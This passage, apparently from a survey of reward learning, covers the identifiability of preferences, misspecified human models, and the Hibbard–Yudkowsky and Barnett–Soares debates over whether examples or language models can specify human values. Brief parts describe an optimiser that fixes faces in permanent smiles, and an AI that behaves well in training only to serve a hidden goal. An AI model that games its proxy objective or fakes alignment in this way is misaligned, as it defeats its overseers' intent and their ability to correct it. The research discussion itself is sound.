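Cao and colleagues prove that two such settings generally determine the whole reward up to one added constant, provided the discount rates or the results of actions differ in suitable ways. The junction is too simple to meet that condition because the person passes through A only once, so adding the same number to the rewards for a and d would change nothing in any setting. Cao and colleagues also mention earlier work on perfectly optimal demonstrators. If the reward depends only on the state, several well-chosen environments determine it up to its scale and a constant.

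The settings must also differ enough that small measurement errors don't become large errors in the estimated reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the learner would divide the change in the log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in that change would become an error of 1 in R(B). It may be hard to find a person who wants the same things in both settings but discounts the future at two known rates. Changing what the person's actions lead to seems more feasible.

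Economists can instead supply the missing information with an assumption. Kang discusses the "anchor action" assumption, associated with Magnac and Thesmar, in which the analyst treats the reward for one action in each state as known. This gives as many known rewards as there are unknown values. If the known rewards are 0.5 for d and 1 for the action at B, the log-odds of 0.4 give a reward of 0 for a. An error in the assumed rewards would carry over to the rewards calculated from them.

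### Wants and rationality inferred together

All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how a person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that must infer this as well. They call the link from reward to behaviour a planner, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. Their argument has six steps:

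1. Behaviour comes from applying a planner to a reward, and the learner observes only the behaviour. To make its task as easy as possible, they suppose that it can already predict what the person would do in every situation.
2. For any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. A person who always takes a might be rational with reward R, or anti-rational with reward −R, always choosing what they like least. They might also have no reward at all and take a by reflex.
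3. The learner therefore needs some other ground for choosing. An obvious one is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.
4. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Some empty explanations come close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing both signs gives a third.
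5. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each human bias is.
6. Whatever the reasonable explanation is, reversing the signs of its planner and its reward gives the same behaviour and adds very little length.

Simplicity would therefore favour the empty explanations, and it could not reliably separate what a person wants from the exact opposite. A second setting doesn't help, because an anti-rational person with reward −R would match the first column of the last table in every row. The potential harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever policy a robot follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

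The fifth step is a conjecture supported by several observations. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of their behaviour would have to include such details. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on rationality have produced no simple method for separating wants from errors, though they accept that this is not proof.

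### Replies, and assumptions that would suffice

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the right explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

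One could also object that even "very little length" can matter. In a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter than another has about 1,000 times its prior probability. That could be enough to choose between R and −R, but the shorter explanation isn't necessarily the right one. If the fifth step is correct, the same arithmetic would make the empty explanations more probable than the reasonable one by an even larger factor.

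Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three empty explanations, but not mixtures of them. It also wouldn't solve the sign problem, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the complexity of either.

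Evidence from inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against a very confident Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. She calls in both cases, but her calculations use different information, so someone who could inspect them might be able to tell which motive she had. To do this with a human brain, they would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

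Another option is to learn the planner and the reward from different data. Skalse and Abate say the impossibility result applies when a learner infers both at once from a single stream of data. They also cite a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues that learned the two in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them, and they hope a small set would be enough.

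Boltzmann rationality with a known b is one sufficient assumption. It excludes the anti-rational person and the person who acts by reflex, so the only ambiguities left in the reward are potential shaping and redistribution, which are harmless if the environment doesn't change. The assumption is strong, though, and if it is false, the inferred reward can be badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that a person's wants can't be learned from behaviour without assumptions about the person, but it doesn't show how strong those assumptions must be.

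### What uncertain choices reveal

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) find weaker assumptions that suffice for simple yes-or-no decisions. In one example, an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller is healthy, any official would let them go, so the decision is no evidence of how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently.

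Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the cost of releasing a sick one. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so one number is enough. If the traveller is sick with probability q, quarantine has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and release has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Quarantine is at least as good whenever

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

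An official who quarantines travellers with a 26 percent risk but not those with a 24 percent risk must have a c of about 0.25. To that official, releasing one sick traveller is as bad as quarantining three healthy ones (0.75 / 0.25 = 3).

A learner can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. When every case is certain, p is 0 and no number of decisions is enough.

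This uncertainty differs from the noise in Bradley–Terry comparisons. The official always makes the same decision at the same risk, and a learner infers how strong the official's preferences are from the level of risk at which the decision changes. Both kinds of choice depend on how much more one thing matters than another, which clear-cut choices do not show.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some systematic mistakes. Suppose an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. A learner that knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold there, using about as many decisions as before. The learner can also find the threshold without being told which measurements the doctor ignores, under a further technical condition that limits how easily one set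 of measurements can be mistaken for another, but the number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

By contrast, assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal does not determine c, even with unlimited data. Kim and colleagues assumed a similar bound for their imperfect demonstrators, and many rewards usually remained possible. A description of how people err can be more useful for identifying what they want than a limit on how large their errors are.

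These results cover single decisions between two options, not sequences of actions. They also require that the learner has the true probabilities and that the person minimises expected cost, at least given the information the person uses. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people often don't. An official who treats a 10 percent risk as though it were 25 percent would appear to care more about public health than they do.

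## Whether examples can fix the boundary of a human concept

The quarantine official can decide every future case with one threshold, because travellers differ only in how likely they are to be sick. Most human concepts are harder to define with a threshold, because a system that learns "clean table" or "happy person" from examples will later meet situations that differ from every example in ways nobody thought to record. Researchers have debated since the early 2000s whether examples can teach a machine the boundary of such a concept.

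The dispute grew out of a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, so a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes as a lawyer would. He suggested that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more intelligent machines as the reward that shapes their behaviour.

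Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine could fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a molecular smiley face, because the two images contain different numbers, but those numbers don't determine whether both count as smiles. In his example, a machine learns from three smiles, labelled positive, and from four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. "A smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all eleven examples, and the difference matters only when the machine later encounters a molecular smiley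 face.

His argument rests on three premises:

1. Any finite set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts.
2. The learner's inductive bias chooses among those concepts, and may not choose the one the person had in mind.
3. When people use a concept because of what they value, its borders depend on considerations that never came up while they were labelling examples.

Yudkowsky concluded that labelled examples alone cannot convey a concept such as "good" to a machine powerful enough to create situations nobody has seen. His concern is that the data people can supply today leave out the cases that will matter later, whereas formal identifiability is about what unlimited data would settle.

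### Counting the concepts

Suppose objects differ in three yes-or-no features: whether they are alive, have a face and have an upturned mouth. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A concept either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. If a person labels five of the eight kinds, three remain unlabelled, and 2³ = 8 concepts still fit the labels. For each unlabelled kind, four of those concepts include it and four exclude it, so a learner that considered all eight concepts equally likely would have learned nothing about the unlabelled kinds.

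Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, which have 65,536 pixels each. There are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no inductive bias would have to see every possible image to learn one of these concepts.

But the same count applies to learning to tell cats from dogs, which neural networks do well. A later comment on the post therefore calls counting arguments against good generalisation wrong, or at least irrelevant, and says that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about inductive biases. Suppose the learner in the small example gives the intended concept a probability of 93 percent and the other seven 1 percent each. If the intended concept includes an unlabelled kind, so do three of the other seven, and the learner is 96 percent confident of the right answer. Adding a million more strange concepts would make no difference if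 they shared the same 7 percent.

Yudkowsky used the count to show that supervised learning depends almost entirely on inductive bias. The objection does not refute that conclusion, but it does mean that we cannot infer the probability of learning a wrong concept from the number of wrong concepts.

Commenters also disagreed about the post's chess example. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a simple label would be enough by asking why nobody programmed a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Researchers later did train networks to play chess from records of games. One commenter thought this was irrelevant to Yudkowsky's point, and another thought it refuted him. These networks show that a complicated category can be learned even though it looked hopeless in 2008. However, the rules of chess define what counts as a win in every possible position, and no such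 rules exist for "happy".

### The tank detector

Yudkowsky uses a story about the US Army to show how an inductive bias can lead to the wrong concept. In the story, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

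Yudkowsky says that he never found an original source and that the story may not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website Gwern.net, concludes that it probably never happened. The investigation collects many conflicting versions. In these, the network is supposed to separate tanks from forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies, but it learns the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed instead. The investigation traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research whose data did not have the flaw.

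A similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background is also misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues built that network in 2016 and made it bad on purpose to test whether people would notice.

The premise does not depend on either story. Christiano and colleagues trained a real system, the simulated hand described earlier, on data that fitted both "grasping the object" and "hovering in front of it". According to the investigation, though, the tank story exaggerates how much this kind of flaw matters in modern systems, and real examples should replace it.

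### Learning to agree with people

Hibbard objected to the tank story for a different reason. In an email exchange before Yudkowsky's post, Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because it describes a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. Hibbard had proposed reinforcement learning, which states the problem without specifying an algorithm, and he said he had never proposed simple neural networks as a route to intelligence.

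Yudkowsky replied that even a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way with the same photographs, so the problem was not a lack of intelligence. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to detect tanks would have seemed stupid.

Hibbard responded that people classify things similarly enough to understand one another, and that they agree very clearly that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to follow that consensus if its training rewarded agreeing with people. He had also given up the idea of permanently fixing the machine's recognition of emotions, and wanted it to keep learning from people.

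This reply deals with much of the argument from unseen examples. A machine that keeps learning could show people a borderline case and adopt their answer, so the original eleven labels would not have to settle everything. (A later section describes systems that ask when they are unsure.) But the reply depends on the machine aiming to agree with people, and agreement needs a definition too. Yudkowsky argues that a machine rewarded for human agreement could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness". The machine would also have to learn the boundary of "real agreement by a real person" from examples.

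### Cases people have not yet decided

People agree about the molecular smiley face as soon as they hear of it, but the third premise is about harder cases, where people have to work out an answer. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a legal and political dispute. If a machine were taught the difference between living and dead people with pictures from Ancient Greece, no amount of such data would show whether switching off her life support was killing. Nobody in Ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided people in her case played no part in labelling the pictures.

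This point is stronger than the one about tanks, because a human-like inductive bias would not be enough. Even a person who had learned the concept perfectly from the same pictures would still have to think about the new case, and might disagree with others who had done the same. Hibbard accepts that no AI can match everyone's classification when people differ, and claims only that an AI would agree with people where they have a consensus.

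However, the example depends on a narrow kind of data, pictures of the living and the dead, which contain no moral arguments. A system that learned from books and court records, which contain many, could pick up the considerations people use in new cases and learn that people often disagree. It might not reach the answer people would eventually settle on, but it would have some basis for recognising that the matter was open.

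Yudkowsky thinks people miss the difficulty because they don't notice their own judgement at work. They exclude the molecular face because of what they want the machine to do, but the exclusion feels like part of the meaning of "smile". Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

### A perfect smile detector

Yudkowsky also argues that a problem would remain even if the examples worked and the machine learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in permanent smiles.

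More examples of smiles would not help here, because the machine already classifies every smile correctly. The developers wanted happiness and chose smiles to stand for it. Smiles and happiness go together in ordinary life, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser can produce smiles without happiness. A success classifier for clean tables could have the same fault if it correctly recognised bare tabletops but counted them as successes even when someone had thrown the plates out of the window.

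The criticism applies more directly to the smile detector than to Hibbard's whole proposal, since he also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness and to value measures such as health and wealth. He had warned that a machine told to maximise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. In the 2006 exchange he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed these changes as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Each change would block a particular failure, but only because someone had thought of that failure first.

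### Natural abstractions

Whether a learner's inductive bias is likely to match people's depends partly on the world. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that most physical systems have short summaries that capture almost everything about them that matters elsewhere, that human concepts largely correspond to these summaries, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at the same ones. For example, a sealed container of gas holds far too many molecules to track, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that matters outside the container. If he is right, a few labelled trees are enough to teach "tree", since the learner already has the concept and needs only the name.

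Some evidence supports him. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a system that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They could predict many concepts that human players use, such as whether a player threatens checkmate, from the activity inside its network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on text with models trained on images. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models about which items resemble each other. The agreement was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

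Other evidence counts against convergence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people could barely see the change, but a network mistook a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistake and trained a new network only on those. The new network could recognise many cats in unaltered photographs. The altered photographs must therefore contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to identify real cats, and networks learn these patterns. Two learners can classify nearly every natural photograph the same way using different features, and then disagree about an image designed to exploit the difference.

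Most of this evidence concerns objects, pictures and board games. It is weaker evidence about concepts like "fair" or "worthwhile", which Yudkowsky would call unnatural categories because what people care about determines their boundaries. But a system that learns from human writing has to predict what people say and do, and their values influence both. Representing human values would therefore help it with its training task, which would not be true of a system trained only on pictures of smiles.

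A system might also be safe without sharing every human concept. For example, a machine that reliably stopped when told to could be harmless even with a poor grasp of happiness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats as serious the worry that inhuman drives could lead to catastrophe when powerful systems meet unfamiliar inputs, but presents it as less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

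### Asking a language model what is good

Barnett (2023) claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the language model GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. He argued that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had expected this to be harder and should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had thought.

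The argument depends on separating three achievements that are easy to confuse:

| Achievement | What it requires | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system can work out what people value | It predicts people's judgements correctly |
| Specifying | Developers have a function they can use to score outcomes | Its scores match people's judgements, including on cases an optimiser would find |
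| Caring | The system acts to bring about the outcomes people value | It does so even when it could get away with something else |

A system could understand human values and still be useless as a scoring function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. Barnett says that MIRI's researchers always expected advanced AI to understand people, and that GPT-4 does not show that an AI will care. His claim is about specifying human values. He argues that because developers can ask GPT-4 a question and read the answer, a later version that also handled images could serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement.

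He supports his reading of the history with MIRI's own publications. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett also cites Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever result its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from its centre. The device can satisfy that request by throwing her out, because the wish left out many things the user cares about, including whether she is alive and unhurt. A language model, by contrast, usually does what its user meant.

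Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that Barnett's kind of evidence misses the point of the essay, which is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences. He puts the amount somewhere between a hundred bits and a billion. The essay doesn't address how hard that would be, and people might manage it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. Predicting what people would say about the mother requires only knowledge, which he had always expected a superintelligence to have. In an earlier reply to Barnett, he compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but was never impossible for lack of them.

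Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI believed a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He argued that if a usable function exists, a developer no longer has to put all of human value into the system's preferences piece by piece, because a short instruction to maximise the function's output would refer to all of human value. One commenter objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another replied that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning at full speed.

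Soares's objection concerns which judgements the function gets right. He said the hard part is identifying outcomes that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can. A model may know to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he argued that matching people on ordinary ethical questions like this does not solve the hard part. He added that most people could not solve it directly either, though careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing an AI at the results of their own further thinking. Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance, and asked Soares to name something that people could do but models could not do by about 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with such an indirect approach by itself.

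Bensinger argues that caring is harder because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with a wrong theory of chemistry will make failed predictions, but an AI can do chemistry well without valuing human welfare. A critic replied that training penalises whatever its designers choose to penalise, including bad conduct. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well because it had worked out that doing so would serve that goal, in which case training would not correct the goal. The later section on trained goals discusses this possibility.

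Barnett has the stronger argument about specifying in ordinary cases. In 2001 Hibbard needed a separate machine to learn happiness from faces and voices. Today a developer can ask a language model about an outcome in plain words and usually get a sensible answer. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such language ability so early. But Soares's objection is about extreme cases, and ordinary questions provide little evidence about those. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post noted that a language model rejects one such case, molecular smiley faces, but people have discussed that example online since 2006, so the model may have read the answer. A better test would use a bad outcome that nobody has described.

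Barnett sets the standard at human-level judgement and considers a higher one unreasonable. Looking back a year later, he wrote that language models generally do what users mean, so they poorly fit the older picture of an AI that pursues a flawed goal to its literal extreme.

### Writing the principles down

If a language model can apply ordinary words sensibly, developers can describe a goal instead of relying on examples alone. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model two answers to a prompt and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They then used the model's choices instead of human comparisons of harmlessness to train a reward model, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

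A rubric is more specific, because it lists what a good answer to one question should contain, with points for each item. For a question about chest pain, it might give 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but recommends the dangerous dose earns 2 of the 15 available points, or 13 percent. A language model decides which items the answer satisfies, and the total can serve as a reward.

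This revives the approach that Hibbard rejected in 2001. He objected to laws because somebody has to interpret them, but a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can now do that. Developers can read the rules, argue about them and change one without collecting thousands of new comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement than on rules. It explains the reasons behind its principles and keeps only a short list of fixed prohibitions.

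Two tests from 2025 measured how well such judges match people. In *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. For a sample of the criteria, they compared the verdicts of a language model, GPT-4.1, with physicians' verdicts. The model's F1 score was about 0.71, where random guessing would give about 0.5. Physicians also disagreed with each other, and in five of seven subject areas the model matched their verdicts better than the average physician did. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) split the task of reproducing 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separate requirements. Their best automated judge scored 0.83 against human graders. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but it is usually easier to check whether code does a specified thing than whether medical advice is suitably cautious.

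These results concern whether the judge applies a criterion as people would, but a rubric can also fail by leaving something out, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the physician who wrote the chest-pain rubric forgot about drug interactions, an answer that combined two incompatible medicines would lose no points for it. A developer can add a general item such as "contains nothing else unsafe", but the judge then has to interpret "unsafe", and its interpretation depends on inductive bias, as the choice between kinds of smile did. Both tests also used answers from models that had not trained against the judge, so the agreement may not hold for answers that a policy has learned to produce because that judge scores them highly.

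## When the assumptions about the human are wrong

Every method described so far relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices. Even a success classifier relies on the assumption that people chose their examples because they show the finished task. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner with no such assumption could not even distinguish a want from its opposite.

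The standard models of human behaviour, such as optimality and Boltzmann rationality, are all wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite decades of research on systematic biases, such as overvaluing near-term rewards and overestimating one's control over chance. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. The practical question is how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong too.

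### Which departures each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate analyze what happens when the learner's model of the person is wrong, for the three most common models in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and fits a reward using its assumed model, but the person behaves differently. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

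| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | None | None |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong rationality coefficient b |
| The person maximises return plus a bonus for varied choices | A wrong size for the bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong size for the bonus |

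Suppose a person orders the best of three lunches 60 percent of the time, the worst 30 percent and the middle one 10 percent. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best lunch but ranks the worst one second. It therefore chooses correctly while the best lunch is available, but picks the worst one when the best is sold out.

The third model tolerates less misspecification than the Boltzmann-rational model does, because a person who values variety may usually take a slightly worse road if it leaves more routes open. The optimality model is the most fragile, and Skalse and Abate conclude that it is essentially not robust to any misspecification.

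None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. The junction from the discussion of identifiability shows why. There, action a earns 0 and leads to a reward of 1 at B, while action d earns 0.5 immediately. If the person's discount factor is 0.91, the route through B is worth 0.91, which is 0.41 more than d. Now suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. A reward of 0.01 for a and 1 at B would explain the behaviour, but so would 900.01 for a and −999 at B:

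900.01 − 0.9 × 999 = 0.91

If a robot plans with this second reward and the person's real discount factor, it values the route at 900.01 − 0.91 × 999 = −9.08, so it takes d. The two rewards differ almost entirely by potential shaping, which is harmless only at the discount factor used to construct it. A small error in the probabilities of a bus's destinations does similar damage if the inferred rewards for those destinations are large and nearly cancel out.

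In their first paper, Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to produce exactly the right optimal policies, and expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), tests this expectation using a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and at most 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large.

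A third theorem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a nearly correct reward after a small change in the observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone can cross a park by the path or over the lawn. If they take the path 51 percent of the time, they seem to prefer it slightly, but if they take it 49 percent of the time, they seem to prefer the lawn. The inferred rewards are opposites, although the behaviour is almost the same.

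This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if the robot chooses wrongly. The results about discounting and dynamics describe the worst case. A learner that favoured small rewards would have chosen 0.01 and 1 at the junction, and its robot would have taken a. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other kinds of data.

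### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters. They prove that if actions can vary continuously, then for any recorded data and any assumed model there is a possible person whose choices are arbitrarily close to the model's but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with an error more than half the largest possible.

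Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether they like low or high numbers. Suppose the learner sees one pick, 0.99, and infers that the person likes high numbers. The person in fact likes low numbers, but picks numbers extremely close to 0.99 a billion times as often as the model predicts. If this bias covers an interval only a trillionth wide, it affects fewer than one pick in a thousand, so the person and the model are nearly identical on average. The learner's inference is still wrong, because the one recorded pick fell inside that interval. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the bias has to occur at exactly the actions in the data.

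They rule out these cases by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the assumed reward moves away from the value that best explains a choice, the choice becomes steadily less probable, at a rate of at least c. A person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, would never switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate had gone up. Under this condition, the expected error is bounded:

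expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers the situations that the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better models of people should be worthwhile. The bound can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, that limit is about 7.3. For comparison, a person who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from a model that picks among four actions at random.

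Their experiments give better evidence that ordinary biases cause only limited errors in the inferred reward. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrators either overvalued near-term rewards or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. Ten people also played a spacecraft-landing game, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from their play. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of behavioural models ranging from near-perfect play to that imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more like the players, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

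However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad or the reward at the goal, so the large, cancelling rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results could not arise. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Together, the results suggest that a slightly wrong behavioural model is tolerable when the designer knows the form of the reward and is missing only a few numbers, but much riskier when the reward could be anything.

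A common bias can still mislead a learner if its model of the human leaves the bias out entirely. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives the example of a person who looks no more than four steps ahead, and so heads for a small nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. In their simulations, irrationality did far less harm when the learner knew its type than when the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality.

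### What a comparison measures

Comparisons depend on a further assumption, about which quantity people compare. In the standard method, an evaluator prefers the clip with the higher total reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were instead. They measure this by regret, which for actions with predictable results is

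regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the expected return from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. Regret is 0 if every action in the clip was optimal and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring one clip to another still follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward.

One of their examples has a car near a brick wall. In one clip, it drives at speed towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1:

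| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| V(end) | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

An evaluator who compared total rewards would choose the doomed car 73 percent of the time, while one who compared regret would almost always choose the escape, as most people probably would.

Regret and total reward also lead to different judgements about luck. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, while the safe option gives 0. Someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of the gamble even if it lost, because taking it was the better decision, while someone who judges by total reward prefers a clip of the safe option to one of a losing gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and how the question is presented.

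They tested the two models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle crossing a grid. The vehicle gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. However, the regret model depends on people recognising good moves, and this task was simple enough for them to do so. It also needs an estimate of the best possible return under each candidate reward, which is harder to compute than the sum of a clip's rewards.

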